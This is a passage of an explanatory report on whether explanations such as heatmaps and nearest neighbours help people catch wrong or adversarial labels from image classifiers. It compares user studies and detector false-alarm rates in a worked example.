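An explanation that gives weak support for a label can still warn users that the label may be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights an artifact outside the lung, which a doctor could find suspicious without knowing the right diagnosis. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely reveal an error this clearly, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, such as the red cross. An AI can also be right when its explanation looks wrong, so users who reject every badly explained label will reject some correct ones. For example,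 people who saw the placebo map with dog breeds rejected more correct labels than any other group.

Users also have to recognise when an explanation gives a prediction only weak support. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that if a map highlights an object, people may conclude that the network used that object, even if it used other features. Heatmaps also seem to give little warning of errors, since participants in *HIVE* who had only a Grad-CAM heatmap to judge by could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. Those were ordinary errors. Heatmaps of adversarial images might look stranger, but no experiment has measured this.

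### Whether the user can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

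Most explanations aren't like this. In another of their examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words don't establish whether the review is positive overall. The LIME patches from the jeep picture have the same weakness, because they show the red cross and leave out much of the vehicle.

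Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They ask whether people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Team did better than both | Team did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases, the team did better than both, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. If they already knew the results, that may have influenced borderline decisions. The five successes came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, and none involved classifying images.

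One result from Nguyen and colleagues doesn't fit a strict version of the theory. They estimate that in ordinary use, a program relying only on the confidence score would judge 80.79% of ImageNet labels correctly, and people who saw only the score would judge 84.79% correctly. People who also saw a map would do about 6 to 8 percentage points better than the program, although Fok and Weld list these maps among the explanations that don't allow verification. But the placebo map produced a gain in the same range, so people may have benefited from having the main object pointed out rather than from learning what the classifier had relied on.

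The theory fits the results for familiar objects well. Someone who knows what a jeep looks like can check the label "ambulance" at a glance, so an explanation saves hardly any effort. Nearest neighbours made little difference in the accept-or-reject experiment with everyday objects.

An explanation could contribute more with the collie that the classifier labelled "Shetland sheepdog", because most people can't check that label on their own. But laypeople often don't know what distinguishes the two breeds, and Fok and Weld argue that people need such knowledge to verify a label. Their theory therefore predicts that nearest neighbours won't help a layperson here, but it doesn't by itself predict that people will do worse with them, as they did in the dog experiment. To explain why people did worse, Fok and Weld would have to add another finding they cite, that explanations tend to increase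 people's trust whether or not the AI is right.

Explanations should help most when users can't name the object but can recognise the decisive difference once they see it. The bee eater labelled "lorikeet" may be such a case.

A better explanation may need to show the alternatives to the AI's answer as well. Fok and Weld describe another maze, with three exits, where the AI says which exit is closest. They conjecture that drawing the path to that exit won't help much, because the user would still have to find the other two paths, but that drawing all three would help. For the collie, this would mean showing collies beside the Shetland sheepdogs. *PCNN*'s method might do this if the attack left "collie" among the likely categories.

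Even perfect verification would have a limited benefit during an attack. Suppose the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the pictures, a person working alone is right on a share $h$, and the explanation always reveals whether the classifier is right. The person then accepts every correct label and works out the rest alone, so their combined accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, the classifier's accuracy $a$ is 10% and the person's unaided accuracy $h$ is 80%, which gives a combined accuracy of 82% with a perfect explanation. On successful adversarial images, $a$ is zero, so the combined accuracy is $h$. A perfect explanation would stop the person from accepting "Shetland sheepdog", but they would still have to recognise the collie unaided.

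Fok and Weld also object to calling it overreliance whenever someone accepts a wrong answer, since people can't know in advance which answers are wrong. They prefer to ask whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would. That is a fair way to judge people, and by that standard someone who accepts a wrong label for an adversarial image may have acted sensibly if the classifier has an excellent record.

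### Explanations change when the image does

An explanation may also fail to show correctly what supports the label. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, found that ordinary flaws in a photograph can distort Grad-CAM maps. In one example, the map for the label "fish" highlighted the fish in the sharp photograph but the man in the blurred version.

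The stronger the blur, the less the maps resembled those of the sharp photographs. Colour shifts had a smaller effect, and orange tints distorted the maps more than blue ones did. Training the network on blurred photographs improved its labels but left the maps distorted. Training it on colour-shifted photographs made the maps even less faithful.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a network on two goals at once:

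$$L = L_y(y, \hat{y}) + \omega_M L_M(\tilde{M}, \hat{M})$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second, weighted by $\omega_M$, penalises differences between the map $\hat{M}$ for the blurred photograph and the map $\tilde{M}$ that an ordinary network produces for the sharp one. The resulting maps are called Debiased-CAMs.

In the first user study, 32 people marked the parts of ten photographs that mattered for the label, then rated maps of the same photographs. For blurred photographs, their average ratings were 3.05 to 4.98 out of 10 for the distorted maps and 6.00 to 7.21 for the corrected maps. Maps made from the sharp originals averaged 7.83.

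The second study tested whether better maps help people recognise what is in a blurred photograph. The 155 participants saw a photograph with a label and a map, then distributed probabilities over ten possible labels. The results depended on the blur:

- With no blur, participants chose the right label 99.0% of the time, so the maps had almost nothing to add.
- With weak blur, they were wrong 18.2% of the time with distorted maps and 9.5% with corrected ones.
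- With strong blur, they were right 79.9% of the time, and better maps did not help. They still rated the corrected maps as more helpful than the distorted ones (0.60 compared with −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3).

The labels on the screen appear to have been correct, so the study shows that a good map can help people confirm a right label in a slightly unclear picture. It doesn't show whether a good map would help them reject a wrong one. Some participants' comments suggest that it might not. One participant couldn't tell what a strongly blurred photograph showed and accepted the suggested label, "French horn". Another thought a misleading map made a blurred garbage truck clearer, and noticed that the map marked the wrong spot only after seeing the sharp photograph.

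In pilot tests, Zhang and colleagues found only small distortions from JPEG compression. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three collections of medical images and found the explanations often unstable, even when people couldn't see the change to the image. Deliberate changes to an image can also distort explanations.

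An odd-looking map may therefore come from an attack or from a blurred photograph with a correct label. A user who treats every odd map as a warning will reject some correct labels.

### Higher trust ratings

Adversarial training is one way to get clearer maps. A program attacks the training images and adjusts the network to label more of the attacked versions correctly. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, to rate Vanilla Gradient maps from a network without adversarial training, one with it, and one that combined it with a filter that smooths the network's internal values.

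Each student saw maps for ten pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and ten small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision (sufficiency) and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
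| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, ordinary clothing pictures | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, attacked clothing pictures | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy, ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, attacked CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The students preferred the newer maps. In a direct comparison, 58% found the third network's maps the easiest to understand, and 15% chose those from ordinary training. Many called the ordinary maps too noisy.

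But the study did not test whether the students could recognise wrong labels. An explanation works as a safeguard only if users trust wrong labels less than right ones. An average trust rating can't show this, because trust may have risen equally for both. The strong-blur condition in Debiased-CAM's second study shows that people can rate maps as more helpful without making better decisions.

Trust rose by about one point, but the networks with adversarial training made roughly twice as many errors on ordinary pictures. They were much more accurate under attack, so whether more trust is justified depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-10, the network with adversarial training alone is more accurate overall only if more than about 17% of the photographs are attacked (this report's calculation). Even then, the attack succeeds on nearly half of the photographs it targets, and a clean,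 convincing map for the wrong label could make those errors harder to catch.

Resistance to attacks also does not make a classifier categorize images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). In one of its tests, 60 participants judged images that two classifiers had labelled differently. Another 17 classifiers agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Users who trust a classifier because its map looks sensible may be wrong to expect it to label the next picture as they would.

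### Ten adversarial images among 10,000

Suppose a user checks 10,000 pictures of everyday objects. Ten are adversarial, and the classifier labelled the rest correctly. At the rejection rates published for Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a user who sees only the label and confidence score would reject about 7 of the 10 adversarial labels and about 1,440 correct ones. With nearest neighbours, the user would reject about 7.5 adversarial labels and about 1,070 correct ones.

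Nearest neighbours would thus save the user about 370 false alarms, a more noticeable benefit than catching an extra half an attack. But more than 99% of the rejections would be false alarms either way. Someone following up would have to check about 207 rejected labels per attack found without explanations, and about 144 with nearest neighbours.

There would probably be fewer false alarms in everyday use. A third of the correct labels in the experiment had confidence scores below 0.3, and another third had scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Users would presumably accept more correct labels if most had high scores. But even if they wrongly rejected only 2% of correct labels, there would be about 200 false alarms for 7 attacks. For half of the rejections to be attacks, users could wrongly reject only about 0.07% of correct labels.

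The assumption that the classifier makes no ordinary mistakes is also unrealistic. The ResNet-34 in the experiment classifies 73.31% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so about 2,670 of the other 9,990 labels would be wrong. Users without explanations rejected 61% of such labels, so they would correctly reject about 1,630. Checking labels would then be much more worthwhile, but mainly because it catches ordinary mistakes.

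Automatic detectors can find changes that people would probably miss. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) changed pixel values in cancer images by at most 0.4% of their range. Their best detector was correct on 100% of the CT scans and mammograms and 90% of the MRI scans, though the detectors did worse with smaller changes.

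But detectors have the same problem with false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports two detectors that caught at least 98.8% of adversarial ImageNet images, but their false-positive rate was just under 55% for the largest changes tested. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its detector's threshold so that about 2% of clean images trigger an alarm. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 pictures and generously assumes that the sparse-autoencoder detector catches every attack.

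| Who or what checks the pictures | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with confidence score | 7 | 1,440 | 0.5% |
| User with nearest neighbours | 7.5 | 1,070 | 0.7% |
| Detector with 98.8% detection, 55% false positives | 9.9 | 5,500 | 0.2% |
| Detector with 100% detection, 2% false positives | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |

(All figures are calculated here.)

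The last detector would look far better in an ordinary test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, where about 98% of its alarms would be correct. This is why *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes another detector, also reports how many attacks that detector catches when only 1% of clean images trigger an alarm. Even that rate would produce about 100 false alarms here.

The detectors were also tested on different attacks from those in the user study. For the first two detectors, the altered images were at most a distance of 1.0 from the originals (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could produce a distance of up to about 24, by this report's calculation.

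A person could still be useful as a second check. If the detector with 2% false positives passed on only the pictures it flagged, a user with the confidence score would have about 210 to judge instead of 10,000. At the same rejection rates, this user would reject 7 adversarial labels and about 29 correct ones, so roughly one in five rejected labels would be adversarial. With nearest neighbours, it would be about one in four. These figures assume that users judge flagged pictures as well as they judge others, but pictures that the detector gets wrong might be harder for people too.
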